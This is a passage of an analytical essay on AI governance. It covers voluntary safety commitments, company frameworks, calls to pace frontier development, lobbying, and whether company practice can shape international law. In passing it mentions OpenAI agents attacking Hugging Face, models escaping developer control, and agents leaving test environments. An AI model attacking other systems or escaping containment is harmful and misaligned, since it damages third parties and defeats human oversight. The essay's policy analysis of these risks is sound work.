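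The G20, which includes both the United States and China, could in principle bring these interests together. Trump was due to host its leaders near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, a few weeks after his speech in Shenzhen. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will put AI at the forefront of the discussions. The British presidency is probably the better opportunity for an agreement on testing standards, although any agreement would still need American consent.

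### How companies kept earlier promises

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to identify thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

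METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Mistral and Zhipu were not among them. xAI's February 2025 framework was a draft covering only future models, and the company missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August. Twelve frameworks is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, and probably more than companies would have published without it.

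It is harder to tell whether companies follow their plans, since each sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing full safety information. Google replied that its models went through rigorous checks, including tests by outsiders. The commitments did not specify who should settle such a dispute. In February 2025, Olson had complained in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that governments should have used the Paris summit to make the voluntary commitments mandatory.

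Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version removed that unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up with more dangerous models and fewer people working to make them safe. But a company that only wanted to keep its market share would make the same argument, and the evidence is not enough to tell which motive is behind the change. Either way, the new policy fits the invented example above, in which a company that acts alone gives up 3 and gains 1. The policy is also hard to reconcile with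 the Seoul promise, which made no exception for a company whose rivals were catching up.

Conditional promises could still help if companies made them precisely and in advance. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would state what they would do in a given scenario, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A company might have to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act. Each participant would then know what to expect from the others, which matters because, in experiments on climate cooperation, people who wanted to avoid a catastrophe stopped contributing to the common effort when they were unsure what threshold would trigger it. The registry would expose choices that companies prefer to leave vague, so they would probably need pressure or a reward to join.

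### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI.

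Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind has more to lose from a common slowdown because it would stay behind. But xAI was also trying to catch up, and Musk endorsed the essay. Endorsing a slowdown does not commit a company to slowing down, however. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and incorporated xAI the same month.

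The outside evaluators are the most credible part of Amodei's plan, because a company can let them in without waiting for anyone else, and outsiders can check whether it has done so. Coordinating the pace is much harder. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since such agreements usually raise prices. Companies that wanted to slow down together would probably need the government's approval. They might also like a joint delay for the wrong reason, because it would protect the leading companies from newcomers, so outsiders would need to see the evidence of danger that justified it.

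### Lobbying

Companies' positions on particular laws reveal more than their essays do. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It would also have allowed the state to sue if a model caused severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Musk had supported it. Anthropic had asked for changes that weakened it and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

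The following year California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, with Anthropic's support. Besides requiring reports of critical safety incidents, it makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework. Several of them were already doing this, and many had promised something similar in Seoul.

The same companies spend money on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI a year later. In February 2026, the month it dropped its unconditional pause pledge, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

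In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, but on 9 September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The two requests are compatible because a single national law could replace stricter state laws and also fill the gaps between them. At the G7 summit in June, Altman had told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", Japan Today reported. In an essay that month, Amodei went beyond a national standard and proposed a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

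Developers have different interests in regulation, and they disagree in particular about whether a public authority should be able to stop a release. The accord that six of them signed gives nobody outside the developer that power. Amodei called the accord "a start", Basu reported, while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

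### When company conduct counts in international law

Companies cannot create customary international law by themselves, because the International Law Commission counts mainly the practice of states and, in some cases, of international organisations. Even if every frontier developer tested its models for weapons knowledge for twenty years, that alone would not make such testing a duty of states. Whether it became one would depend on how governments responded to the companies' conduct.

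The International Court of Justice gave an example in *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Ricans living on one bank had long fished there to feed themselves. They were private people, so their fishing was not state practice. But Nicaragua had never denied that they had a right to fish, and the court attached particular weight to Nicaragua's silence. It held that Nicaragua must respect their fishing as a customary right.

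This reasoning applies only partly to AI, because it concerned two neighbours and a practice that both had known about for generations. According to the Commission, silence counts as acceptance only if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A foreign government that says nothing about an American company's safety tests has not accepted anything, because nobody has claimed a right against that government.

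Governments can do more than stay silent. There are three common ways in which they could turn a company's habit into their own practice.

California turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty when it required developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. International law treats a country's regions as part of the country, so California's statute counts as American conduct. It may carry little weight, though, because the International Law Commission gives less weight to a country's practice when it is inconsistent, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws. The European Union's AI Act is more consistent evidence. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

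*Licensing.* A government that refuses to let a company release a model until it passes a test exercises state power, even if the company designed the test. China already requires companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. Hassabis's proposal would create a similar requirement in the United States if Congress made his tests compulsory. The American order to Anthropic in June was also state practice, but it mainly supports a state's freedom to restrict access to its technology.

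A government can choose to buy AI only from companies that let outsiders test their models. Such a policy counts as state conduct because it governs the state's own commercial dealings. Mengesha suggests that a company's eligibility for public contracts could depend on the quality of its emergency plans. The defence department's quarrel with Anthropic shows that a government can also use its purchasing power to remove a company's safeguards.

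None of this creates a customary rule unless states believe that international law requires the practice (opinio juris). The European Union makes developers report incidents because its legislators decided that they should. A ministry may demand a safety test, like a warranty, to protect itself as a buyer. Even if forty governments passed identical laws, they might all regard them as domestic policy, and any of them could repeal its law without wronging another state. To change that, governments would have to say publicly that they owe each other this supervision.

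The White House accord fails this test despite the president's signature. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it may make sense over time to put the steps into law. Both statements suggest he did not think the law already required those steps. His speech in Shenzhen does not make the United States a persistent objector to a particular safety rule either, because an objection must clearly identify the rule it concerns. The speech would still give American diplomats something to cite if other states claimed that international supervision of AI had become a legal duty.

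### Whether the companies' support helps

The history of ozone protection gives some reason for optimism. The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and fought regulation for more than a decade. In 1986 it came to support international limits. It preferred a rule that also bound its foreign competitors to one that bound only American companies, and it was well placed to develop substitutes. The next year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs, and they later tightened the treaty until it banned them almost completely. DuPont's self-interested support helped to make a strong rule possible.

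AI companies could play a similar role. If a government's own leading companies say that a rule is workable, the government can no longer easily claim that the rule would ruin the industry. The companies also know things that regulators do not, such as how to detect that an agent has left its test environment. Støre's account of the September call suggests that their warnings can move governments to act.

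But DuPont could sell a refrigerant that did not destroy ozone, while an AI developer may have no substitute for its most capable model. Scientists could also measure the damage to the ozone layer, which gave governments independent evidence for tightening the treaty. Most information about AI accidents still comes from the companies that cause them.

The Mail & Guardian article notes that some politicians and technology leaders suspect the largest developers want rules that entrench their dominance. The texts give this suspicion some support. Under the accord, the companies choose their own auditors and write the standards. The Paris call promises companies legal certainty, though it also promises to protect the people they harm. Hassabis's proposed body would depend on the developers for funding, which is a weakness even with a mostly independent board. Once such a body exists, the industry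 may find it easier to persuade governments that nothing stronger is needed.

The two readings are compatible, since a company can make a rule possible and still weaken it. A better test of a company's support is whether it accepts provisions that could hurt it, such as a deadline for reporting accidents, evaluators who may publish what they find, and penalties for breaking the rules. OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach shows why the deadline cannot be left to the company. The accord would fail this test, while Amodei's proposed agency would pass on paper because it could block Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'.

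Governments will need developers' help to write a workable reporting rule, because only the developers know what records their agents keep and how long it takes to search them. But governments do not need the developers' consent to set the deadline, appoint the auditor or fine a developer that hides an accident.
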